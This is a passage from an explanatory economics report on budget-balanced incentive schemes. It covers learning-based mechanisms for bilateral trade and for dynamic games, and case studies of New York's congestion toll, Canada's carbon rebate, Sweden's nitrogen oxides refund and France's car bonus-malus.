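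When Bernasconi and colleagues introduced global balance, they knew that the rate in the hardest case was somewhere between T^(5/7) and T^(3/4). Chen, Jin and colleagues proved in *Tight Regret Bounds for Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (2025) that T^(3/4) is the best possible, and found a better rate of T^(2/3) for independent values. Jin then settled the remaining case, where values are arbitrary and the broker learns one of them. A government department buying supplies is in this position, because it knows its own budget but sees only whether a supplier accepts its price.

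The best single price is a modest benchmark. A mixture of prices can lose money on some trades and recover it on others, and Bernasconi and colleagues show that the best such mixture can produce up to twice the gains of the best single price. When values are arbitrary, no method is guaranteed to match the best mixture, even in the long run, so some possible gains remain out of reach under global balance.

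### Allowing a small overrun

A broker with outside funding can learn faster still. In *Better Regret Rates in Bilateral Trade via Sublinear Budget Violation*, Lunghi, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2025) let the broker run a total deficit of about T^β in the hardest case, where the broker learns only whether people trade. For β between 3/4 and 6/7, the best possible regret is about T^(1−β/3). A deficit that grows more slowly than T^(3/4) doesn't improve the rate, and letting it grow faster than T^(6/7) doesn't improve the rate further.

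The extra money lets the broker use price pairs with a wider gap between the two prices, so it has fewer pairs to test. The method starts with a small set of pairs. If a pair leads to too many trades in which the item is worth more to the seller than to the buyer, the method replaces it with two pairs that have narrower gaps. The broker therefore spends money on wide gaps only where such trades are rare.

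Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the largest useful deficit is about 139,000, and it reduces regret from about 31,600 to about 19,300. The traders receive the deficit, so society loses only the extra cost of raising it, λ per unit. Saving 12,300 in lost trade is therefore worth a deficit of 139,000 only if λ is below about 0.09. With more rounds, λ has to be lower still.

### When the designer must learn what agents want

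In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to agents who affect a shared environment over time, such as countries whose emissions cross borders. In a linear-quadratic game, the environment changes in proportion to the agents' actions, and each agent's costs rise with the square of its effort and the square of the gap between actual conditions and those it wants. The planner charges or pays each agent a fixed amount plus an amount that depends on the state of the environment and the agent's own action.

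If the planner knows the agents' preferences, it can make the best course of action the only equilibrium and have payments sum to exactly zero. The rates on actions and on the environment guide behaviour, and the fixed amounts can balance the budget because they do not affect anyone's choices.

If the planner doesn't know the agents' preferences, it starts with a guess and improves it each season by watching how they respond. It also adds small random changes to the payments, since agents who always faced the same incentives would reveal little about their preferences. These changes shrink over time. The average loss from imperfect behaviour and the average net transfer then both tend to zero.

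The average net transfer may shrink very slowly. With n variables describing the environment and the best choice of random changes, the proven bound on it after H seasons falls roughly like H^(−1/(4n+2)). Halving this bound takes 64 times as many seasons with one variable and more than 16,000 times as many with three.

The total imbalance can also keep growing while its average shrinks, and it can be a deficit. The balanced tax on the four farms avoided this problem because each farm's rebate came from what the others had actually paid. Here each agent's payment depends only on the environment and its own action, so the planner has to predict the total, and its early predictions may be poor.

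A planner with compulsory powers could protect itself by adding a small charge each season that does not depend on what participants do, and so does not change their behaviour. If the charge shrank more slowly than the average imbalance, the planner would eventually have a surplus, but it would still need reserves or credit for the early seasons.

The results also rely on the agents playing the exact equilibrium every season and responding only to that season's payments. A country that expected the planner to learn from its behaviour might pretend that cutting emissions was harder than it was, to get better terms later. The planner must also know how actions affect the environment, which is difficult for cross-border pollution.

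## What happened to the money in real tolls, carbon charges and rebate schemes?

A government that promises rebates before collecting any charges has to predict how people will respond. France predicted wrongly in 2008 and lost more than €200 million in a year. New York, Canada and Sweden each used the money from their charges in a different way.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who gets the money | Intended balance |
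|---|---|---|---|
| New York congestion charge, from 2025 | Drivers entering part of Manhattan | Public transport | Surplus |
| Canadian consumer carbon charge, 2019–2025 | Fuel users | Mostly households, in fixed amounts | Zero |
| Swedish nitrogen oxides charge, from 1992 | Operators of large boilers | The same operators, by energy produced | Zero |
| French car bonus-malus, from 2008 | Buyers of high-emission cars | Buyers of low-emission cars | Zero |

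### New York: a surplus for public transport

Since 5 January 2025, most drivers have paid up to $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. The charge depends on the vehicle, the time of day and how the vehicle enters (Schmidt, 2026, *New York's Congestion Pricing Program*). The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the region's subways, buses and commuter trains, collects the money. Everything left after expenses goes into its investment programme, according to the Regional Plan Association, a civic planning group.

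METRO Magazine gives the accounts for the first month. The toll brought in $48.66 million, of which 68% came from passenger cars and 22% from taxis and other hired cars. Cameras, customer service and other running costs took $9.1 million, and measures to limit side effects took another $2 million. That left about $37.5 million, or 77 cents of every dollar. To refund drivers in full, the city would have had to find the other 23 cents elsewhere.

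New York's congestion toll raised $562 million after expenses in its first full year, against a target of $500 million, according to *NYC congestion pricing tolls rake in $562M during first year*, a news story reposted by RandySF (2026). The MTA reports that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone that year, a fall of 11%. The toll therefore raised about $21 after expenses for each entry lost, whereas the Dutch rush-hour projects paid out about €4 for each trip avoided.

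Speeds inside the zone rose by only 4% on weekdays and 6.2% at weekends, according to Trains' *New York, MTA say first year of congestion pricing is a success*. Buses there moved only 2.3% faster, according to West Side Spirit's *Congestion Pricing Has Raised $550M for MTA, Cut Traffic Too*. Drivers saved more time at the bridges and tunnels into the zone, in some cases as much as 15 minutes each way. Drivers pay the toll once a day, so a commuter who saves the full half hour benefits overall if they value their time at more than $18 an hour. Most drivers save less time than that. As on the two roads, a toll can improve traffic and still leave many drivers worse off if the money goes to someone else.

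These results come mainly from the MTA's comparisons with earlier traffic, which cannot separate the toll's effects from those of other changes in the city. One measure got worse, with complaints about illegally parked cars outside the zone rising by 17%, according to Mass Transit's *NYC marks one year of congestion pricing*. This may be because some drivers now park just outside the boundary.

The MTA is counting on the surplus to support $15 billion of transit projects. At $562 million a year, the toll would take about 27 years to raise that much, so the MTA has to borrow against future tolls, which makes the surplus a requirement. If traffic fell by another 11% at the same toll, congestion might ease further, but the MTA would lose at least $62 million a year, its whole margin above target.

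New York City's congestion toll has so far survived its opponents in court. The federal government began trying to end it in February 2025, but in spring 2026 a judge ruled that the attempt to revoke federal approval was unlawful (Nessen, 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*). In July 2026, an appeals court rejected two suburban counties' bid to stop the toll (Uebelacker, 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*).

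On 18 November the Federal Highway Administration offered $100 million in grants to help other large cities with traffic projects, including congestion charges. By the end of the month, the MTA's lawyers had pointed this out to the judge in the federal case, according to *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (Meyer and Colon, 2026).

New York is good evidence that a congestion toll can raise far more money than it costs. It is much weaker evidence about how to use the surplus, because the city has never tried returning it to drivers. Spending it on transit created a group with a strong interest in keeping the toll, but judges decided the main disputes on legal grounds, not on who received the money.

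### Canada: rebates that many people didn't notice

Canada's federal government introduced a carbon charge on fuel in April 2019, in provinces that had no adequate carbon price of their own. The charge started at C$20 per tonne of carbon dioxide and reached C$80 in 2024. The government sent about nine tenths of the proceeds to households in the province where it collected them. Most of the rest was for businesses, public institutions and Indigenous governments.

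The rebate depended on a household's size and whether it lived in a rural area, not on how much fuel it used, so the rebate left the incentive to use less fuel intact.

A family of four in an Ontario city was due a rebate of C$1,120 in 2024–25. The carbon charge was 17.6 cents on a litre of petrol and 15.25 cents on a cubic metre of natural gas. If the family used 3,000 litres of petrol and 2,400 cubic metres of gas, it paid C$894 in charges, C$226 less than its rebate. If it had used 500 fewer litres of petrol, it would have paid C$88 less and received the same rebate.

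Under Canada's carbon rebate scheme, about 80% of households received more than they paid, according to *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support* (2022). This comparison leaves out any effect of the charge on wages and profits, which Canadian politicians argued about for years. The government also collected slightly more than it returned, because it applied federal sales tax to the carbon charge and kept that revenue, which came to about 0.9 cents a litre on petrol.

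It is hard to tell how much the charge reduced fuel use, because other causes moved the price by several times as much as the charge did. Petrol in Ontario rose from less than C$1 a litre in spring 2020 to more than C$2 in June 2022. The evidence on whether the rebates won public support is better.

The 2022 study surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019, before the charge began, and May 2020. In July 2019, just after the first rebates, only 55% of respondents in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan knew they had received one. In Alberta and British Columbia, which had no federal rebate, more than one in ten thought they had received one.

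| Province | Average rebate people thought they received | Actual average rebate |
|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan | C$268 | C$444 |
| Ontario | C$149 | C$217 |

Support for carbon pricing barely moved. It ended within two percentage points of its starting level in Ontario and rose five points to 32% in Saskatchewan. Party loyalty mattered much more. In the last survey, 75% of Liberal supporters and 32% of Conservative supporters in Ontario favoured it, compared with 81% and 13% in Saskatchewan.

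Ignorance of the rebates does not seem to have been the only problem. In the fourth survey, a random half of 605 people in the two rebate provinces saw a mock tax return with their own true rebate on it. They raised their estimates of the rebate but did not become more supportive of the policy. They also became less likely to believe that the rebate covered what the charge cost them, especially if they supported the Conservatives.

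This last result is odd, because most of these people were in fact gaining. Seeing an exact sum may have made them compare it with an exaggerated idea of what they paid. The experiment did not include information about their costs, so it does not rule out that showing both numbers would have worked better.

In an interview about the study, *General public misunderstands carbon-tax rebates in Canada* (2022), one of the researchers said that Conservative voters were more likely to have seen negative advertisements about carbon pricing and to say the advertisements had influenced them. The researcher's main message to governments was that rebates are not an easy way to win support.

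Switzerland has returned about two thirds of its carbon tax revenue to residents and businesses since 2008. Each resident gets an equal discount on health insurance, which was 5.35 francs a month in 2019. In a survey of 1,050 residents that year, only 12% knew that the public got money back, and 85% did not know about the discount.

The researchers asked a random half of the Swiss respondents to look at their insurance forms. This raised support for the existing tax slightly, by about 0.19 on a four-point scale, but did not significantly change support for raising the tax.

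All the Canadian survey evidence dates from when the charge was still low and the rebate was one line on an annual tax return. The government began paying the rebate quarterly in July 2022 and renamed it the Canada Carbon Rebate in 2024. These changes should have made the rebate easier to notice, but the surveys were done too early to show whether they did.

Whatever effect the rebates had, they did not save the charge. The Conservatives campaigned for years to "axe the tax". In March 2025, the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, set the consumer charge to zero from 1 April, though he kept carbon pricing for large industrial emitters. Households still received a last rebate later in April. The government had always paid rebates in advance, so no new revenue came in to fund this one, although the scheme was meant to balance.

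Canada's experience suggests that a policy can leave most people with more money and still be unpopular with many of them. It does not prove that returning the money is politically useless. The federal charge lasted six years and survived two federal elections, and we cannot know how long it would have lasted without rebates. British Columbia, which used the revenue from its own carbon tax differently, also dropped its consumer tax on 1 April 2025.

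### Sweden: refunds for energy produced

Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to acid rain and smog, began in 1992. Large plants that burn fuel for heat, electricity or industry paid 40 kronor for every kilogram they emitted, for a total of about 600 million kronor in the first year. The state kept a small amount to cover administration and returned the rest to the same plants in proportion to the useful energy each produced.

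Suppose plant i emits e_i and produces q_i units of energy, while all the plants together emit E and produce Q. At a charge of τ, plant i's transfer is

t_i = τ(e_i − q_i E/Q)

These transfers sum to zero because the emissions and the refunded amounts each add up to E. A plant gains if it emits less than the average per unit of energy and loses if it emits more.

The table shows how this works if the average plant emits 0.4 kilograms per megawatt-hour. The payments are in kronor per megawatt-hour.

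| | Cleaner plant | Average plant | Dirtier plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions, kilograms | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Charge | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Refund | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Net payment | −4 | 0 | 8 |

All three plants still have a reason to burn fuel more cleanly, because a plant that cuts its emissions by 0.1 kilograms per megawatt-hour saves 4 kronor in charges and its refund hardly changes. The scheme still favours the cleaner plant over the dirtier one by 12 kronor per megawatt-hour, the same as a charge without a refund would.

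Each plant gets back part of what it pays, as the four farms do when they split their revenue equally, but the effect here is small. A plant that produces 2% of the energy pays 39.2 kronor for an extra kilogram instead of 40.

The refund takes away the incentive to use less energy. Under an ordinary tax, the average plant would pay 16 kronor for each extra megawatt-hour, and its customers would have a reason to insulate their buildings or turn down the heating. With the refund, the average plant pays nothing extra, and the cleaner plant earns 4 kronor for each extra megawatt-hour, although its emissions still do harm. This happens because the money is returned in proportion to output, rather than in fixed amounts as with the four farms.

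Sweden had a practical reason to refund the charge. Measuring nitrogen oxides continuously was expensive, so the charge at first covered only plants that produced at least 50 gigawatt-hours a year. An unrefunded tax would have given customers a reason to switch to smaller boilers, which paid nothing and might be just as dirty. Some of the pollution would then have moved elsewhere instead of falling.

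There was also a political reason. Thomas Sterner and Lena Höglund Isaksson argued in 2006 that companies resist such a charge less when the industry as a whole pays nothing, which makes it easier to set a rate high enough to change behaviour. Sweden's scheme lasted. It took in smaller plants during the 1990s, and the rate rose to 50 kronor in 2008.

Emissions per unit of energy fell by roughly half over the first two decades. Total emissions from the plants in the scheme fell much less, partly because the scheme expanded to cover more plants and more energy. We would expect this pattern from a charge that rewards cleaner production and does nothing to reduce output. But we cannot attribute the whole change to the charge, because many plants also had legal emission limits, and better measuring equipment helped operators find cheap improvements.

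The refund also protects the budget when emissions fall. If every plant halved its emissions, the state would collect half as much and refund half as much. The average plant in the table would pay 8 kronor and get back 8, and each extra kilogram emitted would still cost 40. The state doesn't have to forecast the reduction, because it calculates the refund after it knows what the plants have emitted and produced.

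Sweden therefore shows that a high charge can coexist with strong balance for a long time. We have no similar country with the same charge and no refund to compare it with, so it is hard to say how much energy use the refund encouraged, or whether Sweden would have had such a high charge without the refund.

### France: a scheme that was meant to pay for itself

France introduced its bonus-malus for new cars at the start of 2008. Buyers of low-emission cars received a rebate (the bonus), buyers of high-emission cars paid a fee (the malus), and those in between did neither. The government had promised not to raise the overall tax burden, so it wanted the scheme to break even. Answering a parliamentary question from Voisin (2008), the ministry said it had designed the fees to cover the rebates.

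The official accounts for 2008 are in Mariton (2009), *Rapport d'information sur l'évaluation des effets économiques du bonus-malus écologique*, a report to the French parliament.

| | Forecast for 2008 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Fees collected | €483 million | €225 million |
| Rebates and running costs | €483 million | €439 million |
| Balance | 0 | −€214 million |

The state spent less than it had planned. The whole deficit came from the fees, which fell €258 million short because far fewer people than expected bought the cars subject to them.

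We can see how this happened by applying the 2008 rates to Mariton's figures for the cars people bought in 2007 and 2008. The last two columns show how much each group adds to or takes from the budget, averaged over all cars sold.

| Emissions (g of CO₂ per km) | Fee or rebate | Share of sales, 2007 | Share of sales, 2008 | Effect per car sold, 2007 mix | Effect per car sold, 2008 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
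| 101–120 | −€700 | 20.0% | 35.5% | −€140 | −€249 |
| 121–130 | −€200 | 10.4% | 9.4% | −€21 | −€19 |
| 131–160 | 0 | 45.3% | 41.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 161–165 | €200 | 3.2% | 2.1% | €6 | €4 |
| 166–200 | €750 | 14.8% | 8.9% | €111 | €67 |
| 201–250 | €1,600 | 4.6% | 2.2% | €74 | €35 |
| Over 250 | €2,600 | 1.6% | 0.7% | €42 | €18 |
| **Total** | | | | **€72** | **−€143** |

(Cars below 101 g had larger rebates, but their share of sales rounded to zero.)

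If people had kept buying the same cars as in 2007, the scheme would have made €72 per car. With the cars they actually bought in 2008, it lost €143 per car, or about €290 million on 2.05 million cars. The official deficit was smaller, perhaps because the state paid some of the rebates for cars bought in 2008 the following year.

The forecasters seem to have gone wrong by expecting many more people to claim a rebate but hardly anyone to avoid a fee. With 2007's sales, the fees would have raised about €480 million, almost exactly what the government expected. The rebates would have cost about €330 million, far less than it set aside.

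The start dates slightly worsened the scheme's finances. Rebates applied to cars ordered from 5 December 2007, but fees applied only to cars registered from 1 January 2008. D'Haultfoeuille, Givord and Boutin (2011), in *The Environmental Effect of Green Taxation*, found a large rush to buy the most polluting cars that December, followed by a slump in January. The state never collected fees on the cars bought in the December rush.

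The rates also rewarded very small improvements. A buyer who chose a car emitting 120 g instead of 121 g received €700 instead of €200, so the state paid another €500 to save one gram. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues found that many buyers made this kind of switch. The share of cars in the 101–120 g class rose from about 20% of sales at the end of 2007 to nearly 50% in early 2009. But average emissions were only about 5% lower than if the downward trend of the previous two years had continued.

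Higher fuel prices in early 2008 and the recession later on also pushed people towards smaller cars, so the deficit doesn't measure the response to the bonus-malus alone. But the state loses money when people buy cleaner cars, whatever their reason.

### How cleaner cars create a deficit, and how to fix it

A simpler version makes the arithmetic clearer. Suppose every buyer pays €20 for each gram by which the car's emissions exceed a threshold T, or receives €20 for each gram below it. If the average new car emits A, the state's average receipt per car is

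20(A − T)

The scheme balances when the threshold equals the average. In France, average emissions fell from 149 g in 2007 to 140 g in 2008.

| Average emissions | Threshold | Receipt per car | Receipt on 2 million cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 g | 149 g | 0 | 0 |
| 140 g | 149 g | −€180 | −€360 million |
| 140 g | 140 g | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold to 140 g restores balance without weakening the incentive to choose a cleaner car. With the old threshold, a buyer gets €580 for a car emitting 120 g and pays €220 for one emitting 160 g. With the new one, the buyer gets €400 for the first car and pays €400 for the second. The difference is €800 in both cases. But every car now costs €180 more, so fewer people will buy a car.

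It is hard to know how far to move the threshold. If average emissions fall by 5 g every year and the government always sets the threshold at last year's average, it loses €100 per car every year. To break even, it must forecast the coming year's average and set the threshold there, and each gram of error costs or earns it €40 million. A government that cares only about weak balance can set the threshold a few grams below its forecast and keep any surplus.

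France planned to lower its thresholds, but only by 5 g every two years. Average emissions had been falling by 1 or 2 g a year, so this must have looked like enough, but they then fell by 9 g in one year.

Another solution is to set the rebates only after collecting the fees, as Sweden did. With the 2008 mix of cars, fees averaged €124 per car. After the €200 rebates were paid, this would have covered a rebate of about €300 on cars in the 101–120 g class, instead of €700. The drawback, as on the two roads, is uncertainty. A promise of "somewhere between €300 and €700" may influence buyers less than a fixed amount.

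### Did the French scheme reduce emissions?

D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues conclude that the rebate scheme for new cars raised carbon dioxide emissions. They used records of all new cars to estimate what people would have bought without the scheme, and a travel survey to estimate how far they would have driven. The scheme made the mix of new cars cleaner, but it also increased total sales by about 13%. Making a car produces about 5.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne the car weighs.

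| Short-run effect on emissions | Thousand tonnes of CO₂ per quarter |
|---|---|
| Cleaner mix of new cars | −80 |
| More driving because fuel costs less per kilometre | 6 |
| More driving because people have more new cars | 10 |
| Manufacturing the extra cars | 232 |
| **Total** | **168** |

In total, emissions from private cars increased by about 1.2%. The long-run estimates are much larger, at 9% to 14%, but they depend on the extra sales continuing for years and leading to more cars on the road. Some of the extra sales in spring 2008 may have come from people who bought a car sooner than they otherwise would have. The study also leaves out company cars, and it could not measure whether manufacturers went on to design cleaner models, though it still found an increase when it assumed that manufacturers cut emissions by 5%. The peer-reviewed version, also called *The environmental effect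 of green taxation*, reaches the same conclusion about the policy's overall effect.

The extra sales are the same problem as the extra brick kilns, and a less generous schedule reduces them. In one simulated schedule, cars emitting 61–100 g get the €700 rebate, cars emitting 101–120 g get €200, and cars emitting 121–130 g get nothing. The extra manufacturing emissions fall from 232,000 tonnes a quarter to 29,000, and the long-run effect on total emissions is no longer statistically significant. If people had bought the same cars as they did in 2008, this schedule would have earned the state about €53 per car. It would probably have earned more, because fewer people would have switched to cars with rebates.

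The stricter schedule would have solved the budget problem and most of the sales problem, but it would also have changed the mix of cars much less. Mariton argued that a balanced scheme would have failed, and that the state should accept the cost of sending buyers a clear signal. He thought the rebate was needed to start the change but was no longer essential by 2009. That is a reasonable case for a temporary deficit, though it is weaker if the deficit mainly paid for extra cars.

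### Chasing balance until 2026

The government knew by the end of 2008 that the scheme was losing money, and budgeted for it to lose €161 million in 2009. In January 2010 it lowered the thresholds by 5 g and cut the main rebates from €1,000, €700 and €200 to €700, €500 and €100. But in January 2012 the head of the national audit office told parliament that the scheme had never balanced, despite changes every year, and had cost nearly €2 billion between 2009 and 2011 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 55*, 2012).

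The bonus-malus could easily run a deficit because the French government had put it in a type of account that legally let the treasury cover the shortfall. In 2012 the government moved it to a type of earmarked account that may not spend more than it takes in, except during its first three months. The new account had €234 million in both revenue and spending, and the government cut rebates again to balance it, as budget papers from the Assemblée nationale show.

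A legal requirement to balance the account did not improve the forecasts. The account received a €50 million state subsidy in 2013. The ministry then estimated that the scheme could lose €340 million in 2014 if rates stayed the same, and it relied mainly on higher fees to close the gap, according to an answer published by the Assemblée nationale. The parliamentary report on the 2015 budget described the scheme as back in balance.

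France's scheme of fees and rebates for cars went from a surplus of €375 million in 2018 to a deficit of €604 million in 2024, according to *Le bonus-malus écologique* (Conte, Dutronc-Postel and colleagues, 2026). By 2024, the rebates went mainly to electric cars. Even a large rebate costs little in total when few people buy these cars. If 2% of buyers receive €4,000, the fee on all other cars has to average €82 to cover it. If 20% receive it, the fee has to average €1,000, and if half do, €4,000.

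Conte and colleagues also estimate that about 80% of the people who bought electric cars would have done so without the bonus. The bonus on these cars averaged €4,153, so the state spent roughly €20,800 for each electric car sold because of it. The state also collects about €4,000 less in energy taxes from an electric car than from a petrol car while the first owner has it. The bonus-malus account doesn't include this loss, so the state would bear a cost even if the account balanced perfectly.

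Over the same years, the fees became much harsher. They started at 161 g in 2008 and at 113 g in 2025, although the two figures are not directly comparable because the official test changed. The highest fee rose from €2,600 to €70,000. Conte and colleagues find that, after allowing for how buyers respond, the fee now reduces the emissions of new cars more than the bonus does.

France's record is strong evidence that a government cannot set fees and rebates once and expect them to balance. It is weaker evidence on whether balance is worth having. The deficits coincided with rebates that were too generous, thresholds that moved too slowly, a recession and a boom in electric cars, and no French government tried a balanced scheme for long enough to compare the results.

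In July 2025, the government removed the bonus from its budget. Energy companies now have to fund similar payments under a separate energy-saving scheme, and they can pass the cost on to their customers. Conte and colleagues report a forecast of about €1 billion in fees for 2026. The public account therefore shows a large surplus, although buyers of electric cars still receive subsidies that other people pay for.
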